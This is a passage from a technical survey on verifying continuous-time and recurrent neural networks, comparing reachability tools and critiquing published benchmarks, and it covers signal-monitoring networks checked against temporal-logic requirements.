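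$$x' = -\tfrac{1}{\tau}x + A\tanh(Bx + \theta e^{-t/\tau})$$

A verifier that starts from a box in all five variables also includes hidden states that violate $h = Bx + \theta$, although a properly started network never enters such states. Deviations from this equation decay only as slowly as the leak, so an over-approximation barely contracts in three of the five dimensions.

There is also an error in the printed weights. The second and third rows of $B$ are identical, and several entries of $B$ also appear in $A$. Near the origin, $\tanh(h)$ is close to $h$, so $x'$ is close to $ABx$, and $AB$ should be roughly

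$$\begin{pmatrix} -0.2 & 0 \\ 0 & -0.3 \end{pmatrix} \quad\text{but the printed weights give}\quad \begin{pmatrix} -2.66 & 1.60 \\ 0.77 & 0.76 \end{pmatrix}$$

With the printed weights, almost every path that starts near the origin moves away from it, doubling its distance about every 0.6 seconds. Anyone who uses the benchmark should take the weights from the model files, either in the GitHub repository `verivital/CTRRN` or in `CTRNN_FPA.m`, supplied with NNV, and compute $AB$ before running anything else.

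### What changed by 2022

Four years later, Musau and Johnson were among the team behind NNVODE, which extends the NNV toolbox to neural ODEs. It uses zonotopes for nonlinear differential equations. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues compared it with three other tools on the attractor and on a cart-pole with a recurrent controller. The times are in seconds:

| System and horizon | Flow* | GoTube | JuliaReach | NNVODE |
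|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attractor, 0.5 s | timeout | 13.6 | 1.9 | 1.3 |
| Attractor, 2.5 s | timeout | 42.4 | 5.6 | 6.6 |
| Attractor, 10 s | timeout | 140.2 | 28.4 | 7.5 |
| Cart-pole, 0.1 s | timeout | 183.0 | 3.2 | 67.9 |
| Cart-pole, 1 s | timeout | 1,590.9 | 13.8 | 404.3 |
| Cart-pole, 2 s | timeout | 3,065.7 | 35.5 | 834.7 |

Two tools could now enclose ten seconds of the attractor in under half a minute. NNVODE was fastest at that horizon, but JuliaReach computed smaller sets. NNVODE's running time rose by only 14% when the horizon went from 2.5 to 10 seconds, which suggests that the 10-second run used longer intervals or different settings.

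The timeouts do not show that Taylor models are unsuitable, since JuliaReach also used them, with degree 5 in time and degree 1 in the starting state. For Flow*, the team chose degrees between 8 and 30. A full polynomial of degree 30 in twelve variables has about 11 billion coefficients, which could explain a timeout on the cart-pole. It would not explain the timeout on the shortest attractor run, where a polynomial of degree 8 in five variables has at most 1,287 coefficients. The team reports that it tried three to five settings per problem and was not expert in every tool.

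The cart-pole is the more relevant of the two systems for control, because it is a closed loop with a nonlinear plant. Four variables describe the cart and pole, and the controller has eight hidden neurons:

$$h' = -h + \tanh(W^{\text{rec}}h + W^{\text{in}}p + b), \qquad F = 10\tanh(W^{\text{out}}h)$$

The vector $p$ contains the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity, and $F$ is the force on the cart in newtons. A tool has to enclose all twelve variables together. In these runs, each variable started within 0.0001 of a fixed value, which is about 0.006 degrees for the pole's angle. The successful runs show that tools can follow such a loop for two seconds from practically a single starting point. They do not cover the range of starting points that a real controller would meet.

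### LRT-NG and GoTube

LRT-NG and GoTube enclose the reachable set in a ball or ellipsoid around one central path. *Robustness Analysis of Continuous-Depth Neural Networks* (Neubauer, 2023) presents the theory behind them. LRT-NG is deterministic. It bounds how far the differential equation can stretch the differences between neighbouring starting states, and uses that bound to set the radius.

GoTube replaces this bound with random sampling. Its predecessor, introduced in *On The Verification of Neural ODEs with Stochastic Guarantees* (2020), treats each radius as the answer to an optimisation problem: of all the starts in the initial ball, which one ends up farthest from the central path at time $t$? GoTube searches for it as follows:

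1. It picks random starts on the surface of the initial ball. The surface is enough because solutions cannot cross, so paths that start inside the ball stay enclosed by those from its surface.
2. It simulates each start up to time $t$ and measures the distance from the central path.
3. It estimates how quickly this distance changes between neighbouring starts. This gives a patch around each sample within which the distance stays below $\mu$ times the largest distance found so far, where $\mu$ is a chosen factor above 1.
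4. It adds samples until the probability of having missed a larger distance falls below a chosen limit $\gamma$, and then reports a ball with $\mu$ times the largest distance as its radius.

In the 2022 comparison, $\gamma$ was 0.01 and $\mu$ was 1.5. GoTube's confidence level was therefore 99%, and the radius it reported was 50% larger than the largest distance it had found.

The 99% refers to the sampling procedure. If one repeated the calculation many times with new random samples, at least 99% of the repetitions would produce a ball that contains every reachable state. It does not mean that 99% of the paths stay inside. In an unlucky run, many paths could leave the ball, and nothing in the output would show it. A formula with "always" needs confidence in the whole tube, so a user also has to find out whether the 99% applies to the whole tube or to each time separately. Ten seconds at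 intervals of 0.01 seconds make 1,000 balls, and a 1% risk of error for each would guarantee little about all of them together.

GoTube computes each ball from the original starts, not from the previous ball. According to Neubauer, it therefore accumulates no errors from one time to the next and avoids the wrapping effect. The difficulty moves to the number of samples. The 2020 paper proves a limit proportional to

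$$-\ln\gamma\,\left(\frac{\delta_0}{r}\right)^{2n}$$

where $\delta_0$ is the radius of the initial ball, $r$ the smallest patch radius and $n$ the number of variables. If the patches are half as wide as the ball, the second factor is 1,024 for the attractor and about 17 million for the cart-pole. Higher confidence is cheap by comparison, since reducing $\gamma$ from 1% to 0.01% only doubles the limit.

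Neubauer reports that GoTube clearly outperforms other tools in the size of the starting ball, the horizon and the size of the system it can handle. In the 2022 comparison, however, it was the slowest of the tools that finished on the attractor and the cart-pole, and its sets were usually the largest. The sets are large partly because of $\mu$ and partly because they are balls, and a ball has to be as wide in every direction as the set it encloses is in its widest one.

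### TNODEV

Sayed, Meyer and Ghazel (2025), in *Mixed Monotonicity Reachability Analysis of Neural ODE*, went back to plain boxes and made them fast to compute. Take the equation $x' = -x + \tanh(y) - \tanh(z)$. The value of $x$ falls fastest when $y$ is as low as possible and $z$ as high as possible, so a lower bound for $x$ follows

$$\underline{x}' = -\underline{x} + \tanh(\underline{y}) - \tanh(\overline{z})$$

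where lines below and above mark lower and upper bounds. A similar equation gives the upper bound. A system with $n$ variables becomes one with $2n$ bounds, and a single simulation of that larger system produces the box. If a variable sometimes pushes another up and sometimes down, the method adds a correction, which widens the box. Boxes still suffer from wrapping. For the circling point, these equations make the width grow by the same factor of 535 per turn.

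*TNODEV* (Sayed, Meyer and Ghazel, June 2026) builds the method into a full verifier. The tool first simulates the network from sample starting points and stops if a run violates the requirement. Otherwise it computes a box for the whole starting set. If the box is not inside the safe set, the tool splits the starting set in two and repeats the calculation for each half, until it has proved every part safe or reached its limit. It returns SAFE, FALSIFIED or UNKNOWN. Earlier tools computed one enclosure and stopped, and the paper describes TNODEV as the first sound verifier for neural ODEs to combine all these steps.

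A comparison of single enclosures shows the trade-off. The width is that of a cube with the same volume:

| | TNODEV | NNV 2.0 | CORA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spiral (2 variables), width | 2.031 | 0.507 | 0.467 |
| Spiral, time | 0.30 s | 4.20 s | 24.99 s |
| Attractor (5 variables), width | 0.030 | 0.040 | 0.022 |
| Attractor, time | 0.32 s | 2.16 s | 12.34 s |

The box fits the set badly on the spiral, which rotates it, but was competitive on the attractor. The times give only a rough comparison. NNV handles nonlinear equations with CORA, a library for reachable sets, so the nearly sixfold difference between the NNV and CORA times probably comes from settings. TNODEV also needs a rough initial enclosure from CORA to bound the derivatives. In the full attractor runs, the better of the two simple splitting rules took 34.5 seconds for nine boxes, or 3.8 seconds each, so TNODEV's time of 0.32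 seconds may leave out this preparation or the start-up of parallel processes.

As described, the tool is also not strictly "sound", because it solves the equations for the bounds with a numerical solver and does not add the solver's error to the box. The error will usually be tiny compared with the width of the box, but a result that passes by a very small margin should be recomputed with a tool that bounds this error.

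On the cart-pole, the starting set was again within 0.0001 of one point, with the pole tilted by 0.001 radians. Splitting the widest variable first took 1,019 parts and 2.7 minutes, while splitting the variable with the greatest estimated effect took 32 parts and 56 seconds. Under a third rule, which used extra reachability calculations to choose each split, no part had been proved after 54 minutes.

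TNODEV's requirement for the attractor is odd. The table rounds its starting box and its safe box at the final time:

| | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | $h_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | −0.01 to 0.01 | −0.60 to −0.58 | 0.79 to 0.81 | 0.51 to 0.53 | 0.69 to 0.71 |
| Safe at the end | −1.29 to −1.23 | −0.70 to −0.59 | −0.75 to −0.72 | 0.35 to 0.38 | 2.38 to 2.46 |

Here $x_1$ ends at about −1.26, whereas an attractor at the origin would keep it near 0. The initial hidden states do not satisfy $h = Bx + \theta$, so the network starts in a state that no correct initialization would produce. The start in NNV's tutorial has the same problem. With the printed matrix $A$, $x_1$ would initially move at −1.27 per second from that start, whereas the attractor would move it at −0.04. If the 2022 runs also used this start, their times are still a fair measure of the tools, but not evidence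 of whether the network settles at the origin.

The two boxes also suggest that later papers tested the trained network from 2018, and that its $A$ was printed correctly but its $B$ was misprinted. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues refer to the 2018 paper for the network's design, and Sayed and colleagues print the same equation. (A comment in NNV's tutorial gives a different equation, with a much faster leak and an added bias, but it seems to be a generic template.) Because $h - Bx$ stays practically constant, the change in $h$ must equal $B$ times the change in $x$. Since $x_2$ hardly changes, dividing the changes in $h$ by the change in $x_1$ gives the first column of $B$ as approximately 1.22, 0.13 and −1.37. The first number matches the printed 1.21464, but the other two are far from the printed 1.18810. Multiplying this column by the printed $A$ gives −0.20 and −0.02, close to the −0.2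 and 0 that the attractor requires.

None of these later comparisons includes the pendulum. Adding it would be useful because it has a driving signal, so a tool must enclose the effects of every allowed input over time as well as every starting state.

### Reachable sets, safe regions and formulas

Most of these studies computed sets without checking a temporal formula:

| Study | What it established for continuous-time networks |
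|---|---|
| Musau and Johnson | Accuracy in simulations; no reachable sets |
| Manzanas Lopez and colleagues | Reachable sets for the attractor and cart-pole; a safe distance between two cars; robustness of image classifiers |
| Neubauer | Reachable sets, either guaranteed (LRT-NG) or with a confidence level (GoTube) |
| Sayed and colleagues (TNODEV) | State inside a box at the final time; a safe distance between two cars; robustness of image classifiers |

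The cruise-control test comes closest. It requires the gap between two cars to stay above a safe distance for five seconds, which amounts to $G_{[0,5]}(\text{gap} \ge \text{safe distance})$. Both studies verified it, but with a feedforward controller, which has no memory. The neural ODE models the cars. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues needed 0.86 seconds when that model was linear and 998.7 seconds when it used tanh.

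For the cart-pole, TNODEV checks the state only at the final time, so a pole that swung too far and came back by then would pass. For the attractor, the safe box is a narrow region around where the paths end. The proof therefore shows how tight the enclosure is, but little about whether the network behaves as intended.

*Efficient Robustness Verification of Neural Ordinary Differential Equations* also checks final outputs, verifying that a small input change does not alter the network's decision. It proposes a solver whose time steps come from a discrete set, and propagates bounds through the steps this solver can take.

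*Bridging Neural ODE and ResNet* (Sayed, Meyer and Ghazel, 2025) bounds the difference between a neural ODE's state after one unit of time and the result of a single large step, $x_0 + f(x_0)$. The error has the same form as the Taylor term at the start of this section, $\tfrac{1}{2}f'(\xi)f(\xi)$. For $x' = -0.2x$ with starting values up to 1, the single step gives $0.8x_0$ and the exact solution is $0.819x_0$, so they differ by at most 0.019, which is within the computed bound of 0.02. One can then verify the single-step model instead of the neural ODE, enlarging its output by the bound. However, computing the bound requires an enclosure of all the neural ODE's states during that time, so the method does not remove the need for continuous-time reachability analysis.

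### Proving one formula about the attractor

Consider the requirement that $x_1$ comes within 0.2 of zero in at most ten seconds and then stays there for another ten:

$$F_{[0,10]}\,G_{[0,10]}(|x_1| \le 0.2)$$

For the attractor's own equation, $x_1' = -0.2x_1$ with $|x_1(0)| \le 1$, the margin can be calculated by hand. Because $|x_1|$ never increases, the margin in a ten-second stretch is smallest at the beginning. If the stretch begins at time $s$, that margin is $0.2 - |x_1(0)|\,e^{-0.2s}$. The operator $F$ takes the largest of these margins, which occurs at $s = 10$. The worst initial value is $|x_1(0)| = 1$, so the margin is $0.2 - e^{-2} \approx 0.065$. From that initial value, $|x_1|$ first falls to 0.2 after 8.05 seconds.

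The simple enclosure at the start of this section also proves the formula. It bounds $|x_1|$ by 0.138 at ten seconds. During each later half-second, $|x_1|$ is at most 1.12 times the bound at the start of that half-second, so it never exceeds 0.155. This gives a guaranteed margin of 0.045, which is smaller than the true margin but still positive.

To prove the same of the network, a tool must start from all outputs with $|x_1| \le 1$ and $|x_2| \le 1$ and the matching hidden states $h = Bx + \theta$. It must then enclose the states for 20 seconds and show that $x_1$ stays within 0.2 for some ten-second stretch that begins by the tenth second. The sets must cover whole time intervals. NNV's tutorial describes its output only as one set per time step, so whether those sets also cover the time between steps needs checking. Evaluating the formula on the sets with reachset temporal logic is enough,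 because all paths can satisfy the inner condition from the same moment.

If the network behaves like the attractor, the enclosure at ten seconds may be up to 48% wider than the true set. The simulations are encouraging because subtracting their largest error, 0.0096, from 0.065 leaves a margin of 0.055, but they cover only 100 starting points.

The published runs fall short of such a proof. They cover at most ten seconds of motion, and each variable starts in a range 0.02 wide, while the formula needs ranges of width 2 for the outputs. Dividing the square of starts into pieces 0.02 wide gives 10,000 pieces. If each piece took 7.5 seconds, as in the NNVODE run, checking the first ten seconds of motion would take about 21 hours. Larger pieces would probably do, because the attractor pulls neighbouring paths together. But splitting all five variables as if they were independent would give about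 10 billion pieces, some containing hidden states from which the formula is false, so it is much better to verify the two-variable equation.

An invariant can replace the enclosure over the second ten seconds. Suppose the enclosure shows that every path is inside the box $|x_1| \le 0.2$, $|x_2| \le 0.1$ at ten seconds. This holds on the attractor, since $x_2$ has shrunk to at most $e^{-3} \approx 0.05$ by then. The tool then only has to bound the right-hand side of the network's equation along the four edges of the box. On the edge $x_1 = 0.2$, the attractor has $x_1' = -0.04$, so the network's $x_1'$ has to be within 0.04 of that value everywhere along the edge. If the motion points inwards on all four edges, no path can leave the box, and $|x_1|$ stays within 0.2 for as long as the equation applies.

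## Checking a network that monitors a signal

A monitor does not affect its own inputs, so the verifier has to track only the network's hidden state and not the state of the plant. This makes the computation easier than for a controller of the same size. Writing the requirement takes more thought, because a change that prevents missed alarms can cause false ones.

### What to require of a monitor

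Most requirements on monitors are versions of these five:

- The monitor raises an alarm for every fault.
- It does so within a stated delay.
- It raises few alarms when there is no fault.
- Its verdict survives sensor noise up to a stated size.
- It agrees with a reference formula that defines the fault.

Checking a monitor only for missed faults, only for false alarms, or only for robustness to noise is not enough. A monitor that always raises the alarm misses no faults, and one that never raises it gives no false alarms. Both are robust to noise because their output never changes.

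The rate of false alarms depends on how often each kind of signal occurs, so a proof about a set of signals cannot establish that the rate is low. It can show that no signal in a given quiet range raises an alarm. A trained network will not reproduce a formula's boundary perfectly, so a practical property requires the network to agree with the formula only when the formula's robustness margin is above some $\delta$ or below $-\delta$. If the formula concerns samples that have already arrived, the verifier can run the margin-computing ReLU network of Hashemi and colleagues beside the unrolled monitor and search for a signal on which they disagree.

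Suppose a sensor reads about 1 during a fault and about 0 otherwise, with an error of up to 0.1 either way. The alarm is on when the monitor's hidden state $h$ is at least 0.8. A delay requirement is then

$$G\big(G_{[0,1]}(0.9 \le x \le 1.1) \rightarrow F_{[0,1]}(h \ge 0.8)\big)$$

and a false-alarm requirement is

$$G\big(-0.1 \le x \le 0.1 \rightarrow h < 0.8\big)$$

The delay formula requires the alarm to be on for at least one of any two successive samples at fault level. It does not cover faults that last only one sample. Both formulas account for sensor noise, because their ranges contain every possible reading error. Neither formula covers readings between 0.1 and 0.9, so a fault that develops slowly would need its own formula.

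### A one-neuron alarm

Consider a monitor with a single tanh neuron:

$$h_t = \tanh(0.5\,h_{t-1} + x_t), \qquad h_0 = 0$$

A fault is present from the first sample, so every $x_t$ lies between 0.9 and 1.1. Since tanh is increasing and both weights are positive, the state is lowest when every input is 0.9 and highest when every input is 1.1.

| Step | Lowest state | Highest state | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
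| 1 | tanh(0.9) = 0.716 | tanh(1.1) = 0.801 | undecided |
| 2 | tanh(0.358 + 0.9) = 0.851 | tanh(0.400 + 1.1) = 0.905 | on |
| 3 | 0.868 | 0.914 | on |

This proves that the alarm turns on by step 2. The alarm then stays on for as long as the fault lasts, because a state of at least 0.8 leads to a next state of at least tanh(1.3) = 0.862.

The delay formula also covers faults that begin later, when the hidden state is no longer 0. If every reading is between −0.1 and 1.1, the state never falls below −0.2, since tanh(−0.1 − 0.1) = −0.197. From −0.2, a fault raises the state to at least 0.664 after one sample and 0.843 after two, so the formula holds for all time. If the sensor can also produce large negative readings, the state can be close to −1 when the fault begins. It may then reach only 0.380 after one sample and 0.797 after two, just short of the threshold, and the alarm comes one sample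 late.

The false-alarm formula needs no such assumption. Even from the highest possible state, 1, a quiet reading gives at most tanh(0.6) = 0.537.

Most published experiments on recurrent classifiers check local robustness, a narrower property. They test whether the network's decision at one chosen step of a recorded signal stays the same under noise of a given size. The small monitor fails this check at step 1 of a fault. With readings of exactly 1, the state is 0.762 and the alarm is off, but noise can raise the state to 0.801 and switch the alarm on. This change is harmless because the requirement allows the alarm at either step. A monitor whose alarm never comes on would pass the check at every step.

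### Linear bounds and selective splitting

Intervals were exact for one neuron, but with more neurons they lose the links between values. A tighter method encloses each activation between two straight lines that are valid over its input range. Starting from the score difference between two classes, the verifier works backwards through the time steps and replaces each activation with whichever line is safe for the sign of its coefficient. This gives a linear lower bound on the difference:

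$$m(x) \ge \sum_t a_t \cdot x_t + b$$

If the noise at each step has Euclidean length at most $\varepsilon$, the smallest value of the right-hand side is its value at the recorded signal minus $\varepsilon \sum_t \lVert a_t \rVert$. If this smallest value is positive for every rival class, the noise cannot change the decision.

The same procedure works for sigmoid, which has the same shape as tanh. The gap between the lines is small where the curve bends only one way, as tanh does between 0.9 and 1.1, and larger when the range contains zero, where the curve switches from bending upwards to downwards. For tanh on [−2, 2], the tightest pair of lines is 0.40 apart everywhere, and the recurrent weights carry that error into later steps.

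One remedy is to split the range and check the two halves separately. Splitting a ReLU at zero removes its error, but splitting tanh on [−2, 2] at zero shrinks the area between the lines by only about 30%. Because every split can double the number of cases, the choice of neuron matters. Lin and Hong (2026), in *Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement*, rank the neurons at each time step with SHAP, which estimates how much each part of a network contributes to its output. They split only the highest-ranked neurons, in time order, so that tighter bounds at early steps also tighten the bounds at later ones. For tanh and sigmoid in LSTMs, their method chooses the split point that leaves the smallest area.

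They illustrate this with invented numbers. The correct class scores at least 0.18 and its best rival at most 0.21, so the result is "unknown". Splitting one neuron at step 1 gives bounds of 0.23 and 0.19 in one half and 0.27 and 0.17 in the other. The correct class scores higher in both halves, which proves the decision.

In the experiments, the noise radius rose from 0.005 to 0.1 in increments of 0.001 until the unsplit method failed, and the refinement then tried the same radius. These are some of the results for 64 hidden units, out of 50 samples each:

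| Data | Steps | Recovered, ReLU | Recovered, tanh |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 images cut into strips | 8 | 32 | 30 |
| CIFAR-10 images cut into strips | 32 | 12 | 4 |
| Pen strokes of handwritten digits | 30 | 10 | 9 |
| Pen strokes of handwritten digits | 45 | 3 | 6 |

On LSTMs with 16 hidden units, splitting recovered 32 of 43 failures at two steps but only 8 of 50 at seven.

These figures count a sample as recovered if its proved radius grew by at least 0.001, so they do not measure robustness to a fixed amount of noise. The tables do not list the radii reached. The radii are also small. A colour image cut into eight strips has 384 values per step, so a perturbation of radius 0.1 spread evenly across them changes each value by about 0.005. Refinement always took longer than the unsplit method. Lin and Hong leave to future work streaming classifiers and event-level properties, which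 a fault monitor needs.

### Star sets

Like a zonotope, a star set has a centre $c$ and a list of vectors $v_i$, but linear constraints link the numbers $\alpha_i$ that multiply them:

$$x = c + \sum_i \alpha_i v_i, \qquad C\alpha \le d$$

This makes it easy to compute exactly the set of values a ReLU network can produce. If a neuron's input can take either sign, the verifier makes two copies of the star. It constrains the neuron's input to be at least 0 in one copy and at most 0 in the other, where it also sets the neuron's coordinate to 0. To move to the next time step, the verifier multiplies each star by the recurrent weights and adds the new input's vectors to the list. The numbers $\alpha_i$ still represent the noise at each earlier step, so the verifier can trace a bad output back to a complete input signal.

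Tran, Choi and colleagues (2023) implement this for ReLU networks in *Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Star Reachability*. They also implement an over-approximation that uses the triangle relaxation instead of copying the star. The bounds for the triangles come from either linear programs or a faster, looser estimate, and a "relaxation factor" sets how many neurons get only the estimate.

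One test of the exact method used a small speaker-recognition network with one recurrent layer and 25 inputs. Each input was a vector of 40 numbers, repeated at every step, and noise could change each number by up to 0.01 at each step. At 20 steps, the exact method was on average about ten times as fast as the unrolling tool RNSVerify. Its median time was 0.18 seconds, but the slowest input took 378 seconds. For that input, the number of stars grew from 3 at five steps to 34 at ten, 377 at fifteen and 4,181 at twenty, or about 1.6-fold per step. If this continued, 40 steps would produce about 63 million stars.

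The over-approximation ran on the six larger networks that Jacoby and colleagues used for RnnVerify, their invariant-based tool. The table lists the number of proofs out of 25 and the average time for some of the results at 20 steps.

| Memory units | RnnVerify | Star sets, no relaxation | Star sets, full relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12 (151 s) | 25 (0.13 s) | 24 (0.05 s) |
| 8 | 2 (14 s) | 17 (11 s) | 9 (0.07 s) |
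| 4 + 4 | 8 (2.6 s) | 21 (509 s) | 12 (0.43 s) |
| 2 + 2 | 25 (8.3 s) | 9 (92 s) | 6 (0.28 s) |

The paper's abstract reports a speed-up of 100 to 5,000 times for the over-approximating method. Most of the fully relaxed runs are in this range, but 7 of the 24 listed have speed-ups below 100, and one is only 6. Without relaxation, the method was slower than RnnVerify in 6 of the 24. Over all 2,850 combinations of network, input and length, star sets proved 2,463 cases without relaxation and 1,978 with full relaxation. RnnVerify proved 2,191 in these runs, though Jacoby and colleagues had reported 1,919.

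The proofs behind RnnVerify's better results in the last row of the table are in doubt. In the RnnVerify paper, Jacoby and colleagues report that all 25 inputs to the small network are robust at every length from 2 to 20. Tran and colleagues found counterexamples for 12 of them at 20 steps. They also report that RnnVerify still returned "robust" for all 25 when the noise was a hundred times larger, at size 1. Part of the disagreement may arise because Jacoby and colleagues checked only whether the second-ranked speaker could overtake the first, but that hardly explains the result at size 1. Running the counterexamples through the original network would show which tool is right.

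### LSTM gates

Applying a ReLU to a star set produces one or two star sets, but an LSTM also multiplies its gates by its memory. *Formal Verification of Long Short-Term Memory based Audio Classifiers* (Pal and Johnson, 2023) proposes a rule for multiplying two star sets, but the rule is wrong as printed because it multiplies the centres and keeps the original vectors, leaving out the cross terms.

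Suppose a gate lies between 0.4 and 0.8 and the memory between 4 and 6. The product can be written as

$$(0.6 + 0.2\alpha)(5 + \beta) = 3 + \alpha + 0.6\beta + 0.2\alpha\beta$$

with $\alpha$ and $\beta$ between −1 and 1, so it ranges from 1.6 to 4.8. Keeping the old vectors gives at best $3 + 0.2\alpha + \beta$, which ranges only from 1.8 to 4.2. The rule therefore misses values that the network can produce, and a proof that uses it is not sound.

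The reported success rates for recordings of Japanese vowels also appear inconsistent. With noise of 50% of the mean, 74.9% of the sequences were robust when the noise was on all twelve features, but only 68.2% were when it was on one. A classifier that withstands noise on all twelve features also withstands it on any one of them, so the first rate cannot be higher if that feature gets equal noise in both tests. Unless the code uses a different rule from the paper, these rates are not evidence about LSTMs.

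Sound methods exist for LSTMs. *Automated Functional Decomposition for Hybrid Zonotope Over-approximations with Application to LSTM Networks* (2025) breaks an LSTM's equations into simpler functions before enclosing them. For example, a product $fc$ equals $\tfrac14\big((f+c)^2 - (f-c)^2\big)$, which contains only sums and squares. The same paper mentions sparse star sets as another recent method for LSTMs.

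### One step or the whole signal

The exact results on the small speaker network show that local robustness at one step does not guarantee it at others. Input 2 is robust after 5, 15 and 20 steps but not after 10, and input 8 is robust after 10, 15 and 20 but not after 5. Of the 25 inputs, 13 are robust after 20 steps, but only 11 are robust at all four lengths. If another system reads the network's output at every step, checking only step 20 is not enough.

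Checking every step would show that noise never changes the verdicts on one recording, but not that those verdicts are correct or that the monitor handles a fault that starts at a different time. The delay formula above covers every starting time and every pattern of readings within its ranges.

*Formal Verification of Local Robustness of a Classification Algorithm* (2025) partly extends verification from single recordings to whole sets of signals. Its networks classify anomalies from histograms of a time series. For one type of anomaly, the paper derives constraints on the histogram that guarantee the classification, so the result covers every time series whose histogram satisfies them.

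The reference value matters when a monitor outputs a number instead of an alarm. In *Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks using Star-Based Reachability Analysis*, Pal, Manzanas Lopez and Johnson (2023) checked one network that estimates a battery's charge and another that estimates how long a jet engine will last. Both are convolutional, so they apply the same small filters along the signal and have no hidden state. Each input had 30 time steps.

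For the battery, the estimate had to stay within 5% of the actual charge. With noise on a single feature, it did so in all 100 test cases, even at 10% noise. When all five features were noisy, the number of passing cases fell from 100 at 1% noise to none at 2.5%. Noise on the last time step alone gave the same success rates as noise on all 30 steps, so the estimate apparently depends mostly on the latest reading. Checking the cases with noise on only the last step also took far less time.

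For the engine, only 13% of cases passed at the lowest noise level. Pal and colleagues note that the network tracks the true remaining life poorly. Since the requirement compares the output with the true value, an inaccurate estimate fails even without noise. Comparing the output with the network's own noise-free output would separate sensitivity to noise from inaccuracy.

They also consider a temporal property, that the estimated remaining life should never increase. To check it, they fit a straight line to the successive bounds and treat a falling line as a guarantee. But the sequence 10, 8, 9, 6 has a falling trend line and still rises once. The verifier should check every successive pair instead:

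$$G(r_{t+1} \le r_t)$$

where $r_t$ is the estimate at step $t$.

### Classifiers with a sliding window

Researchers have recently begun to apply temporal requirements to networks that read a signal through a sliding window. *Verifying STL Properties of Sliding-Window Neural Classifiers under Adversarial Perturbations*, by Xaver Fink, Borja Fernández Adiego and Joost-Pieter Katoen, covers robustness requirements in STL for such classifiers. RWTH Aachen announced the paper in *Paper at RExAI 2026*. The classifier these researchers study at CERN is convolutional, not recurrent.

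The network's only memory is its window of $W$ samples, so a disturbance has no effect once it has left the window. To check a formula over several verdicts, one can place a copy of the network at each position and let the copies share the samples where their windows overlap. Unlike in a recurrent network, approximation errors do not carry over from one copy to the next. However, each copy must process the whole window, which for the CERN classifier can be 630 samples on two channels.

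That classifier helps operators align a crystal that steers stray particles out of the Large Hadron Collider's beam. Fink, Fernandez Adiego and colleagues (2026) explain in *Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment* that a false detection can end the search at a poor angle and that a missed detection forces a repeat scan.

The study tested robustness with adversarial attacks, which search for harmful noise, instead of proving it. On 296 test windows, the classifier was correct 93.9% of the time. Under plausible noise, one attack failed to change the verdict in 79.4% of windows, and training on attacked examples raised this to 86.2%. With twice the noise, the figures were 39.2% without this training and 57.8% with it. The true robustness rates may be lower, because an attack can miss harmful noise.

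The sequence experiment is more relevant to temporal requirements. In a test on one scan, a single noise pattern changed the verdicts from aligned to partly aligned over a stretch of neighbouring windows. Errors in overlapping windows can therefore occur together, and multiplying their separate error rates would badly underestimate the risk of a missed detection. Such errors may also get past a rule such as "three detections in a row", which would filter out most errors if noise that changed one window's verdict had no effect on the next.

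The noise in this test must be consistent, because a sample that appears in ten windows carries the same error in all ten. *Provable Robustness for Streaming Models with a Sliding Window* (2023) also treats a harsher case, in which an attacker can alter a sample differently in each window. It bounds the change in performance at each step by a sum over the samples in the window, where each term depends on how much that sample was altered. A guarantee for the harsher case also covers consistent noise, but will often be weaker than necessary.

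Preprocessing makes formal proof harder. The CERN software subtracts each window's mean and divides by its standard deviation, so noise in the signal also changes the scaling. Verifiers need special rules to bound the square root and the division. Leaving preprocessing out gives misleading results. When Fink and colleagues let an attack alter the zeros that pad short windows, one tool reported that 71.6% of windows withstood it. When they ran the attacked windows through the real software, 91.9% did. A proof that starts from the normalised signal can instead overstate robustness. In a nearly flat window, dividing by a small standard deviation magnifies the noise, possibly beyond the range that the proof covers. Scaling with fixed constants from the training data avoids both problems.

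### A monitor that can output "unknown"

A monitor checking an STL formula about the future can either wait for the remaining samples or predict the verdict. *On the Stability and Realizability of Recurrent Polynomial Surrogate Ternary Logic Gate* (Damera, Matheu and colleagues, 2026) presents a recurrent network that predicts the verdict, with three possible outputs: −1 for violated, +1 for satisfied and 0 for unknown.

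The finished network is a logic circuit in which each neuron is a two-input gate and the hidden state is a row of three-valued cells that all start at 0. During training, a polynomial with nine coefficients replaces each gate, because gradient methods need smooth functions. The conversion to gates tests candidates and keeps those that make the circuit's verdicts best match the trained network's on example signals. Rounding each polynomial separately would let small errors build up through the recurrence.

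The three values follow a logic devised by Stephen Kleene. "False and unknown" is false, because the missing value cannot change the answer, while "true and unknown" is unknown. A gate is information-monotone if replacing a known input with 0 either leaves its output unchanged or changes it to 0. If every gate in the circuit has this property, so does each step of the circuit. A failed sensor can then leave the monitor without a verdict at that step, but it cannot reverse the verdict. This property does not guarantee accuracy, and even a circuit that always outputs "unknown" has it.

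The size of the memory comes from the formula. An "always" or "eventually" over $w$ time steps needs $w$ cells, and an "until" needs $2w$. For a robot in a maze, one of the test formulas is

$$G_{[0,3]}(\text{heading to goal}\; U_{[0,3]}\; \text{at goal})$$

which gives 4 + 8 = 12 cells.

This count, which Damera and colleagues present as a minimum, is one only if the circuit stores every recent value. A circuit can monitor "always" over the last 100 steps by tracking only how long ago the condition last failed and how long ago it was last unknown. Each has 101 possible values, counting "not in the last 100 steps", which makes 10,201 combinations. Nine three-valued cells have 19,683 possible states, so nine cells are enough where the rule gives 100. The rule still provides a convenient starting size without a search by trial and error.

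The experiments used six formulas and 816 trajectories of 20 steps each. One version of the circuit learned from the exact verdicts, while a more cautious version learned to output "unknown" wherever the rounded inputs did not determine the verdict.

| Monitor | Mean accuracy | Verdicts not reversed when one input is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Exact formula, samples so far | 38.2% | not tested |
| Plain recurrent network | 71.4% | 91.3% |
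| Ternary circuit, exact labels | 69.8% | 91.7% |
| Ternary circuit, cautious labels | 64.0% | 96.7% |

The plain recurrent network was the most accurate on average. The cautious circuit reversed its verdicts less often, but the proof does not cover the whole circuit. Only 76% to 86% of the gates in the finished circuits belong to the small set that gives both stable memory and information-monotone behaviour. Using only those gates lowers accuracy too much. In tests, the cautious circuit reversed no verdicts on some formulas, but the theorem does not guarantee this.

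### When a learned monitor is worth having

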